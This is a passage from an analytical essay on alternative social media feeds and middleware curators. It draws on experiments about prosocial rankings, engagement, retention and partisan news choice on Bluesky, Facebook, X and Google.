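For You is far cheaper to run, at about $30 a month, mostly for electricity. It runs on a gaming PC in Spacecowboy's living room. In December 2025 Spacecowboy turned down offers of help and wanted to keep it "a pure hobby project with no financial side", but For You now offers a $5-a-month subscription, *Turbo*, which considers 38 percent more posts and, according to For You, makes users 10 percent less likely to press "show less". If only 1 percent of the feed's 72,000 daily users subscribed, it would bring in $3,600 a month, more than the news feed earned from advertising in a year. A flat fee also gives the developer no direct reason to keep subscribers scrolling.

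A feed like MySky costs much more to run, because it must collect and analyse the text of every post. Stray says the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month, and lets other developers use MySky's so that they needn't pay for their own. This is a practical version of the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues raised about a browser plugin. Likes are public and cost almost nothing to process, while judging whether a post is constructive takes a model and the money to run it. Hobbyists would therefore tend to build feeds based on likes, even if users had no preference between the two kinds.

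Graze has released free software for personalising feeds, which it says it modelled on the For You feed. In its tests, personalised feeds got two to six times as many likes, reposts and replies as the unpersonalised posts they were drawn from, and over 80 percent of the people it surveyed said they would probably use the feed again. The company says it doesn't want to optimise for time spent, but wants an experience that "keeps people opening an app every day". In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, daily opening is the better goal, because the far-sighted self decides when to open the app.

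Bluesky has an AI assistant, Attie, meant to make feeds easier to build, but Zhou and colleagues report that it was still in testing and that people couldn't reach it from the main app. Its use so far is therefore weak evidence of whether ordinary users want to describe a feed in words. Attie may also meet some hostility. Two of the interviewed creators ban AI-generated images from their feeds, and a third runs a service that labels them. People who dislike AI-generated art might still accept AI that sorts posts, but their dislike probably makes them less receptive to it.

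### How far Bluesky resembles other networks

Bluesky's users are unusual. The network leans left, and many users arrived in November 2024, when people unhappy with X left after the American election. People who have already changed networks over how one was run are probably more willing than most to change feeds. If only 2 to 7 percent of them use the most popular alternative feed on a given day, the share on Instagram might well be lower, at least with a similar selection of feeds and similar publicity.

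Bluesky's political lean particularly affects constructive feeds. On other networks, strong partisans would give up the most by choosing one, but on Bluesky they have fewer opponents to hear from. Lagidze (2026) remarks in *Bluesky lost half its active users* that people there rarely seem to disagree. MySky's users may therefore be giving up less than they would by using the same feed elsewhere, and MySky's success there doesn't show that it would appeal to people on both sides of a divided network.

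The network is also shrinking. Lagidze cites Similarweb's estimate that the mobile app averaged 22.1 million monthly users at the end of 2024 and 10.7 million in the spring of 2026. An open market in feeds wasn't enough to keep the users who left, though many may have left because their friends did, or never discovered that the market existed. The remaining users have had longer to find feeds they like, and more of those who disliked all the feeds have had time to leave. Either effect alone could raise a feed's share of today's users.

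Finally, the market lacks a serious commercial competitor. For You, which runs on a computer in a living room, and MySky, a university project, have only had to compete with Discover, and some users have chosen them over it. No company with TikTok's data and budget has offered Bluesky's users a feed designed to keep them on it for as long as possible, so nobody knows how many would have pinned that one instead.

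## Whether feeds ranked for other goals keep their users

The people who use MySky chose it, so its success on Bluesky doesn't show how other people would react to such a feed. Thompson's argument implies that other people would gradually stop using it, because a feed ranked for something other than engagement gives them less of what they want. Researchers have tested this by changing people's feeds, usually without telling them how, and recording how much they kept using them. Platforms have run similar tests.

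### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest academic test came out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the contest that preceded MySky. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, studied 9,386 American adults who installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week. Whenever one of them opened Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, the extension intercepted the first few dozen posts and could reorder, remove or add to them before they appeared. A little over a quarter of the participants formed a control group, whose feeds stayed as the platforms had ranked them. The rest each got one of five new rankings:

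- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that a classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same, but also moved down insults, threats, scapegoating and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts, mostly with ones that went against party stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California.
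- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, matched to the person's interests, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The study ran for six months around the November 2024 presidential election. The new rankings started between early September and late October, so people had them for roughly three to five months.

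The table gives polarisation and reported experience in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differ from each other, and time in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
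| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The polarisation index, which combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from it, fell very slightly. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. The result for warmth alone could more easily be due to chance than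 the result for the whole index. The rankings had no measurable effect on wellbeing.

### Less time on Facebook, more on X

The changes in time are small partly because participants didn't spend long on these sites to begin with. On their computers, they averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the reported changes amount to a fall of about 7 percent on Facebook, a rise of about 11 percent on X and a fall of about 11 percent on Reddit. Total time on the three platforms fell by 11 seconds a day, which could be due to chance.

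The headline time figures in the bottom row of the table may describe only two of the five rankings. They are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankings combined, although the other three rankings had quite different effects. A simple average of all five gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit, so the rise on X may be less than half the headline figure.

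Even so, two rankings clearly increased time on X, which is evidence against the view that a platform's own ranking already holds people's attention as well as any ranking could. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may be able to do more good without losing business. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post on the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, they say they don't know why X differed from the other two platforms. Epstein and colleagues' findings suggest one possible reason. If X's ranking favours posts that people reply to because they object to them, moving those posts down could make the feed more attractive.

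But time on X fell by half a minute a day, or about 17 percent, under Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the bridging in Community Notes. Diverse Approval used a model's predictions of what both sides would like instead of real ratings, and it drew everyone's posts from the same pool without considering their interests. A bridging feed that did might have done better. Replacing the political posts in people's feeds can't be the whole explanation, because Challenging Stereotypes also did that and time on X rose.

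The rise on X also came from a minority of participants. Before the experiment, the typical participant used X on a computer for less than 15 seconds a day. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the rise disappeared. So the new rankings kept regular users on X a little longer but didn't attract people who rarely opened it.

The extension also worked only on computers. Someone who found Facebook duller on her laptop could switch to her phone, which still showed Facebook's own ranking, and the study would have recorded only the lost minutes on the laptop. The results could therefore overstate how much time a platform would lose if it changed everyone's feed on every device. They could also understate it, because people who still had the old feed on their phones had less reason to give up the platform.

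### Worse experiences from two of the rankings

The experience index is based on whether people reported that, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the fall. The other three rankings had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

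Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often depressing and that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted. Both rankings also showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed political posts that users may have valued. The team couldn't test the rankings on users and improve them first, as a company would.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the feed served people badly. Someone who reads about a war has seen something bad for the world, but may still be glad to know about it. However, the index also gives credit for learning something useful. A feed with more news ought to help with that, yet people with Add News did no better than the control group on a quiz about recent headlines.

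Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did best overall. It reduced polarisation without measurably worsening people's experience, and total time on the three platforms hardly changed. It is also the one most like MySky, which uses similar classifiers. Time spent on Facebook on computers would still have fallen by about 7 percent, so Facebook's managers would have less reason to like the result than X's managers would.

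The time participants spent on the platforms was a poor guide to how they felt about their feeds. Participants who leaned Democratic reported worse experiences under the new rankings but spent about as much time on the platforms as before. Other participants reported little change in their experiences but spent about 0.7 minutes a day less. The difference in time between the two groups could be due to chance, but the difference in experience is less likely to be.

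### Trials in which people had to keep visiting

A smaller experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), focused on hostile political posts. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for political violence. For some participants, a browser extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for a week, while others got extra ones. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

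People who saw fewer of these posts ended the week feeling about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. They felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but not calmer or more excited. Their use of X changed as follows.

| | Control group | Fewer hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to X per day | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Rate of liking posts | 4.96% | 4.15% |
| Rate of reposting | 0.74% | 0.46% |

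None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the difference in time spent. Piccardi and colleagues infer that any effect on engagement is small. That is plausible for visits, but the rate of liking was about a sixth lower and the rate of reposting more than a third lower. With 727 people in this half of the study, drops of that size are hard to distinguish from chance, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would care about much smaller ones. The researchers also told participants to use X every day, so the number of visits partly reflects how well people followed instructions.

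The same problem affects the most encouraging result from Bluesky. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 active users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which they call "diversified extremity", moved constructive posts up and moved down toxic posts and posts from people who had posted more than five times that day.

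After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80 percent more moral outrage than the newest-first feed, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). In the same period, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. One of the four statements in the enjoyment score was that they intended to keep using Bluesky after the study, so the score partly reflects whether they planned to return to the network, but not to a particular feed.

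In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady went further and said that people did not leave the new feed out of boredom. His study couldn't really show that, because participants had to keep the assigned feed as their default for all eight weeks, log in twice a day, and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Bored participants who wanted to complete the study would have kept using the feed.

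In the published peer review of Brady's paper, a referee asked whether people could simply log in twice, like the first post they saw and leave. The plan then was to recruit people who were new to Bluesky. The researchers later recruited existing users, which makes the behaviour more natural, but kept a rule about logging in. Another referee thought people probably wouldn't want a feed that didn't show them engaging content.

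Some people dropped out despite the rules, and the newest-first feed had the highest dropout rate. This fits Mosseri's claim that people like Instagram less without ranking, and suggests that a welfare-serving curator needs to be good at both finding posts people like and avoiding posts that harm them. The diversified feed did both, since it started from posts each person was likely to engage with.

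The study also compared the diversified feed with a fairly weak engagement feed, which a group of academics built using a few days of each person's activity. People might enjoy the diversified feed more than that one and still find TikTok's harder to stop using.

### Changes that reduced use

Other experiments found clear drops in use. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, didn't measurably change.

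In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Time spent fell here too. This supports the pessimists more directly, because the researchers removed only posts that people are supposed to be better off without. Yet time on X rose when Stray and colleagues moved toxic posts down. This may be partly because hiding a post leaves the user with less to read, while moving it down puts another post in its place. If so, a curator that removes unpleasant posts needs plenty of others to show.

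Facebook ran a test in 2020, which The New York Times reported that November. The company had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a program to predict their answers, and moved down the posts that users were predicted to call bad. People saw fewer such posts but opened Facebook less often. Facebook then adopted a weaker version of the change that did not reduce visits.

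The fall in visits may be the hardest result for optimists to explain. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the far-sighted self decides whether to open the app, so fewer visits suggest that people found the changed feed less worthwhile even on reflection. A fall in time per visit is easier to explain, because it could mean that people were leaving when they wanted to.

However, a post can be bad for the world but good for the person reading it. Examples might include a well-made clip that humiliates the other side, or a truthful report of a massacre if people were judging the event rather than the report when they answered. Facebook was ranking posts for their effect on society, so its users faced the same public-good problem as with bridging. The test therefore doesn't show that people would visit less if a curator ranked for their own good.

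### Longer visits and lasting users

Even a company that cares only about the size of its audience could be wrong to maximise engagement, if more engagement now means fewer users later. Suppose a platform's users spend 30 minutes a day on it, and 98 percent of them stay each month. A new ranking raises daily use by 5 percent, to 31.5 minutes, but annoys people slightly, so only 97 percent stay each month.

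| Months after the change | Total daily use, old ranking | Total daily use, new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 minutes | 3,150 minutes |
| 1 | 2,940 | 3,056 |
| 5 | 2,712 | 2,705 |
| 12 | 2,354 | 2,186 |

The figures are per 100 people using the platform at the start. A month-long test would favour the new ranking, and the company would adopt it. But the old ranking would have been slightly better by the fifth month and about 8 percent better after a year.

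Measuring how often this happens requires the platforms' own data. In *Ranking by Engagement and Non-Engagement Signals* (2025), Cunningham and colleagues drew on published evidence and a workshop with experts from industry and academia. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but that platforms can retain more of them by also using signs of a post's quality and people's answers to surveys about individual posts. Thompson is right that engagement is informative, but companies need other information too, even for their own purposes.

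In 2026, Meta described an example from Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. In randomly selected viewing sessions, a one-question survey asks users how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Most users never answer one, so Meta trained a small model to predict the answer for any user and video from the predictions its main ranking program already makes.

In the surveys, when Facebook's earlier rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed only 48 percent of the time. The new model raised this to 63 percent. Facebook now modestly boosts videos that the model predicts will be a good match and moves down those it predicts will be a poor one.

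In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.8 percent. Some improvement was to be expected, because Facebook had trained the model on answers to that survey. But total engagement also rose by 5.2 percent, a large gain for a company that has spent many years tuning its ranking for engagement. Meta also reports that more users kept coming back, but gives no figure.

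Reels still ranks mainly by engagement, and the survey score is only one input. Companies also tend to publish the experiments that went well. A video can match someone's interests perfectly and still keep her up too late. Meta has shown that it can satisfy people's stated interests while holding their attention. Serving what people would want on reflection is harder, because some would want to watch less.

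### Tolerating a feed and choosing it

Almost all these experiments measured whether people left the feed they were given. In an open market, people would choose among several feeds, which is a much harder test.

Suppose the platform's feed is worth 10 units a day to a user, a more constructive feed is worth 9, and leaving the network is worth nothing. She would stay if the platform assigned her the constructive feed, but she would pick the platform's feed if she had a choice between the two. With a million users like her, an experiment that assigned the constructive feed would lose none of them, even though none would choose that feed in a market. The experiment would show that users tolerate the constructive feed, but it would not detect the 1 unit a day each of them loses, because that loss is too small to make anyone leave.

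Users' preference for a feed might show up in how much time they spent on it, but time is an imperfect measure. If a user preferred the constructive feed because it let her stop after twenty minutes, she would choose it, but the experiment would record her shorter visit as a loss.

Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could remove the extension at any time and return to the platform's own ranking. They would lose little money by doing so, since the researchers paid $5 for each of two later surveys and entered people in a draw for $500 if they kept the extension for five months. On 10 January, 5,294 people still had it. Participants with new rankings were about as likely as the control group to complete the later surveys, and people removed the extension at a fairly steady rate in every group. If the new rankings had been intolerable, participants who had them would probably have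 dropped out more often than the control group.

But to use that way out, participants had to notice that their feed had become worse and blame the extension. The recruitment survey had mentioned small changes to what they would see, but not what kind. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 74 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. That is encouraging for a platform that wants to reduce hostility without driving people away, but less so for an independent curator, because people rarely install something whose effect they can't notice.

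If participants had known that their feed was meant to make them less hostile, some would have reported warmer feelings to please the researchers, so there was a scientific advantage in not telling them. But people who choose a curator read its description first. The word "constructive" might attract someone who is tired of arguments and put off someone who suspects that the feed favours its builders' views. A feed could therefore do better or worse once people know what it is for.

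Evidence that users tolerate a feed is most useful to whoever sets the default. Most MovieLens users never switched recommender, so a platform that made a constructive ranking its default could probably reach most of its users as long as they didn't mind it much. The experiments suggest that users would tolerate some such rankings, at least on X. This evidence is of little use to a curator that users have to seek out, because tolerating a feed doesn't give them a reason to look for it.

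Brady and colleagues came closest to testing choice. Their instructions promised that, at the end of the eight weeks, they would explain the assigned feed to participants and let them keep using it. By then, participants would have known what the feed was like and would no longer have had to open it. The number who kept it would therefore be better evidence of what people want than the enjoyment scores, although some would have kept it out of inertia because it was already their default. A fairer test would return everyone to the feed they had before the study, offer all three feeds with a plain description of each, and count how many people were using each one a few months later.

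## Whether people would choose curators that favour their own side

A user choosing among several plainly described feeds could deliberately pick the one that favours her own party and still be glad of it a year later. Critics of middleware worry about users like her at least as much as about those who scroll late into the night. If enough people chose as she does, a market that served everyone's reflective preferences could still divide the public.

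Hogg and colleagues say the most common criticism of middleware is that people who pick their own curators will see fewer views they disagree with and believe more false claims that suit them, until the two sides share too few facts to hold a debate. Corrections would also reach fewer people. When a central platform labels a false post, everyone who sees the post sees the label, but a middleware label reaches only people who have opted in, and trust in fact-checkers often splits along party lines.

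Partisan curators pose a different problem from curators that maximise engagement. Someone who regrets an evening of political clips has mostly harmed herself, but a user who endorses her partisan curator on reflection may harm other people, for example by spreading false accusations against people who vote differently or by voting because of a false story. If a curator gets better at asking her what she wants, it will only give her more partisan content.

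A partisan feed can also harm the user herself without her noticing. If it misleads her about whether a medicine works, she is worse off, but she won't regret choosing the feed unless she finds out.

### What Google shows people and what they click

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) examines whether ranking programs or users' own choices lead people to partisan news. The researchers recruited several hundred Americans around the elections of 2018 and 2020 and used a browser extension to record the Google results each person saw. They compared these with the results people clicked and with all the news sites they visited. Each site was scored from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows the difference in scores between the average strong Republican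 and the average strong Democrat.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Google results they clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed Democrats and Republicans much the same news, but both then chose sites that better suited their politics, and strong Republicans did so most. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) similarly found that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google Search than through other browsing.

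A partisan curator would therefore give people more of what they already tend to pick. But even the largest gap in the table is about a tenth of the full scale, roughly the distance between Salon and Jacobin, two left-wing publications. The figures also record clicks and visits, which are often quick or habitual, so they can't show that people would choose a one-sided feed if they stopped to think about it.

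In both years, about 12 percent of participants made 90 percent of all visits to unreliable news sites. They were mostly older people who identified as strong Republicans. Strong partisans who read more news from their own side also tended to read more unreliable news, though unreliable news isn't always partisan. A curator built for this audience might find loyal subscribers without attracting most of the public. That would limit how far an open market could divide people, although a small group can still do a lot of harm to others.

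### Signing up for news from one side

Subscribing to a newsletter resembles choosing a curator more than clicking a link does, because the reader decides in advance to let someone else pick the stories. In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) offered people who had voted for Joe Biden a weekly newsletter with the top three stories about his economic relief plan from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. The researchers told a random half that they would fact-check the stories and flag any with errors. They offered another group stories from Fox News, a conservative channel, again with or without fact-checking.

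| Newsletter and readers | Signed up without fact-checking | Change with fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC, all readers | 49.7% | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| MSNBC, readers with strong views | 59.7% | −6.2 points |
| MSNBC, moderate readers | 45.0% | +4.5 points |
| Fox News, all readers | 34.3% | +10.0 points |

Readers thought that fact-checking would make the newsletter more accurate, and they could have ignored the flags, so if accuracy was all they wanted, fact-checking shouldn't have deterred any of them. Chopra and colleagues infer that some Democrats with strong views wanted news that confirmed their beliefs.

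Still, more than half of the readers with strong views signed up for the fact-checked MSNBC newsletter, and about 44 percent of the Biden voters who were offered fact-checked Fox News stories signed up for those. Many of these readers were willing to see corrections or the other side's news. But they signed up for only three stories a week about one law, which is a much smaller commitment than letting a curator choose their whole feed. Some may also have signed up and never read the newsletter.

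*News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by the same three researchers, who varied what people believed about an outlet's bias. People lost interest in an outlet they thought was biased against their side, but not in one they thought was biased in their favour. The researchers estimated that readers give about equal weight to accuracy and to having their beliefs confirmed. If so, a partisan curator could be somewhat less accurate than a neutral rival and still keep its readers, but it couldn't ignore accuracy altogether.

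In research from Louisiana State University, people also viewed a news aggregator more favourably when it personalised stories to their politics (Dolan, 2020, *Study sheds light on how online news algorithms can skew your picture*). The researchers warned that this might reduce attention to high-quality mainstream sources.

### Readers who prefer less opinion

People may put up with slant because they can't easily get the same news without it. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, tested this with a news app that let readers change how articles were written but not which events they covered. A language model rewrote stories from the Associated Press news agency in several versions. For example, the conservative version might call a tax on inheritances a "death tax" and the liberal version an "estate tax". Readers picked a version with a slider and could change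 it at any time.

One randomly chosen group could pick a liberal version, a conservative version or the regular one. Democrats spent 24 percent of their time on the liberal version and Republicans spent 25 percent on the conservative one, while the group as a whole spent 37 percent of its time on the regular version. Another group had an option called Facts Only in place of the two political versions. They spent 46 percent of their time on it and only 18 percent on the regular version, even though that was the default. The researchers paid people to use the app for ten days, but the pattern was much the same after the payments ended.

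This counts against the critics' fear that most people want partisan news. The experiment also supports the view that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. People in a control group, who were given one version at random without a label, spent about the same time reading whichever version they got, but those given negative or politically slanted articles were less satisfied with the news.

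However, nobody in the experiment could choose between Facts Only and a version that favoured their own side, the choice that matters most here. The averages also don't show how reading habits varied between people. An average of 24 percent of Democrats' time on the liberal version could mean that about a quarter of them read nothing else, or that all of them read it for about a quarter of the time. The first pattern would divide the public more than the second. The app also gave everyone the same stories, whereas a partisan curator can leave out a scandal on its own side.

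### When someone asks people what they want to follow

*Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026) provides the best evidence that people might choose less partisan news if asked. The researchers recruited more than 3,000 American Facebook users in early 2025, asked how partisan and how reliable they wanted the news pages they followed to be, and then looked at which pages they actually followed.

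Liberals and conservatives both wanted news that leaned toward their own side, but typically less strongly than the pages they followed. The average gap was about as large as the one between MSNBC and The New York Times. Nearly everyone wanted reliable news, but the pages they followed were less reliable than they wanted.

Many people had not sought out the news pages they followed. When asked how they usually came to follow a news page, only 28 percent said they had searched for it. The rest said someone had shared a story from it or Facebook had recommended it. Seventy percent couldn't remember the last news page they had followed, and of those who thought they could, only 8 percent named the right one.

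About a week later, the researchers showed some participants a list of 12 news pages they didn't follow, from across the political spectrum, along with pages they already followed. Participants could follow or unfollow any page with one click, and the researchers neither paid nor encouraged them to make changes. Some also saw how reliable or how partisan each outlet was. Another group saw the reliability ratings without the one-click list.

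| What people received | Pages added per person | Partisan slant | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to choose | 1.90 | Fell | No clear change |
| Prompt and reliability ratings | 2.00 | Fell | Rose |
| Reliability ratings only | 0.09 | No clear change | No clear change |

Seventy-one percent of the people who received only the prompt changed at least one page. Across all the groups with a prompt, the average slant of people's pages moved towards the centre by 0.24 standard deviations, about half the initial gap between partisans and independents. The pages' average reliability rose by 0.21 standard deviations when people got ratings along with the prompt. Both changes were still there four weeks later, when people had dropped only 5 percent of the pages they had added. Following a new page also more than doubled the chance that people visited that outlet's website in the next month.

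People might have picked balanced pages to please the researchers. To test this, Braghieri and colleagues told one group that the research team could no longer see which pages they followed, and asked for access again only at the end. Reliability rose in this group too, slightly less than in the original result, but the difference wasn't clear.

An earlier experiment by Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. *Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024) reports that changing people's feeds substantially changed the news they read, and that news from the other side reduced polarisation. People could turn the offers down, so the results suggest that at least some partisans will accept news from the other side if it takes one click. But people may not seek out such news, or even think to, without an offer.

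### Choosing outlets and choosing a curator

These experiments are weaker evidence about curators than they might seem, because someone who picks a curator for her whole feed has to give up other curators, while someone who follows an outlet from the other side can keep all of her own. The Facebook users became more balanced largely by adding opposing outlets, and less by moving to centrist ones.

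Suppose a user follows four left-leaning outlets, each scoring −0.5, and adds two right-leaning ones, each scoring 0.5. The average score of the outlets she follows moves from −0.5 to about −0.17. But if her curator shows her nine posts from the left for every one from the right, what she sees averages −0.4. Levy found that Facebook's ranking did reduce people's exposure to news from the other side. A user's choice of outlets may therefore have little effect unless her curator's ranking reflects it.

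People's choices also depend on the options they are offered. Braghieri and colleagues offered a balanced list and left out outlets with low reliability to avoid spreading misinformation. Only 6.3 percent of the people who received just the prompt added any news outlet from outside the list over the next four weeks. Their choices from the list weren't random and brought them closer to what they had said they wanted, but they might have chosen quite differently from a list full of partisan outlets. An open market wouldn't guarantee a balanced list, and if people find curators as they find news pages, many will take whichever one a friend or a favourite politician recommends.

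Curators may also be harder to judge than outlets. The Facebook users estimated the partisanship of their news pages fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61 between their estimates and the actual scores, but for reliability the correlation was only 0.19. Many people know roughly what Fox News's political leaning is, but few would know a new curator's leaning or notice which stories it had left out.

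However, most of the Facebook users wanted only a mild lean towards their own side. A curator that showed mostly sources from their own side, plus the best from the other, might suit them better than a party feed or a strictly balanced one. It is unknown whether they would choose it over a party feed.

Separate curators might reduce the harm to others in one way. Capozza and colleagues point out that on a shared platform, each reader's clicks help determine what other readers see. If the keenest partisans moved to their own curator, their clicks would have less influence on everyone else's feed, provided that the other curators didn't learn from those clicks. But their posts and the opinions they formed would still circulate.

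### Standards, defaults and leaving people alone

The strictest remedy is to set minimum standards for every curator. Hogg and colleagues suggest measuring how far each one connects people across political divides or drives them apart. Low-scoring curators might have to carry a warning or accept a smaller share of the platform's revenue. At the extreme, platforms could exclude those that kept scoring badly.

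A minimum score for bridging would exclude more than party propaganda. Keller imagines a version of YouTube curated by a group affiliated with Black Lives Matter, which might fail because many conservatives would dislike what it showed. A feed for a religious minority might also fail in a country where most people disapprove of the minority's beliefs. These curators serve people whose views the majority tends to ignore, so requiring them to win the majority's approval would defeat their purpose.

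Somebody would also have to set the standard. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be "no good decider" for the most controversial questions, and suggest settling them by democratic deliberation. That might produce a fairer standard than a company or a minister would, but it would still create a body with power over political feeds. Fukuyama proposed middleware because he feared what would happen when the wrong people inherited such power.

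A gentler remedy is to make a bridging curator the default and let anyone switch to another. Many people would probably stay, as most MovieLens users did with the recommender they started on. Capozza and colleagues cite a study of X by Gauthier and colleagues in which few users switched feeds voluntarily, and the effects of the earlier feed lasted even after people switched, so the choice of default could matter for a long time.

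Liberals can object to both remedies. An adult may subscribe to a socialist newspaper or a conservative one, and nobody makes the publisher win the other side's approval first. They can argue that she should be as free to choose her curator. A minimum standard takes away some of her options, while a bridging default keeps them all but relies on her inertia to give her a feed that somebody else thinks is good for the country.

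Supporters can reply that liberals accept limits on freedom to prevent harm to others. This reply works well for threats and harassment, because the victims never subscribed to the curator that spread the abuse, and a rule against it doesn't require anyone to decide which politics is balanced. The reply is weaker for one-sided news, because any harm to others usually comes from subscribers forming opinions and acting on them, as citizens are entitled to do.

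The evidence of harm is also mixed. Capozza and colleagues review several Facebook experiments that greatly changed what people saw without consistently changing polarisation. In another study, researchers paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, a more liberal channel, for a month. Several of their attitudes became more moderate, but the effects largely faded after the study ended. However, research in the same review found that anti-refugee incidents rose with local Facebook use and fell during outages, so social media can harm people even when surveys detect little change in attitudes. None of this shows that partisan curators would cause enough harm to justify a minimum bridging score for all of them.

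Supporters have a better reply about defaults, which is that a platform has to start new users on some feed. Today's defaults also rely on users not changing them, usually for the company's benefit. A bridging default takes nothing away from people who know what they want, as long as they can switch easily and the platform keeps their choice. Liberals can still ask who picked the default, though this question applies to any default.

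The last option is to leave the choice to users and help them make it. Facebook already prompts people to review their privacy settings, and Braghieri and colleagues think it could also prompt users to review the news pages they follow. In an earlier version of the paper, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) also said that governments could require such prompts or that third-party apps could offer them. A similar prompt for curators would be fairly easy for liberals to accept, although someone would still have to decide which curators to list. It would help people whose feeds are more partisan than they want, but would do nothing about people who want a partisan feed and know it.

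A bridging default has much the same weakness. Suppose a network has 100 users, and 12 of them make 90 percent of the visits to unreliable news, as in Robertson and colleagues' study. If those 12 switch to a partisan curator and everyone else keeps the default, it can affect only the remaining 10 percent of those visits. The other 88 users may see fewer attacks on their opponents, but the critics' worst fears were mostly about users like the 12 who switched.
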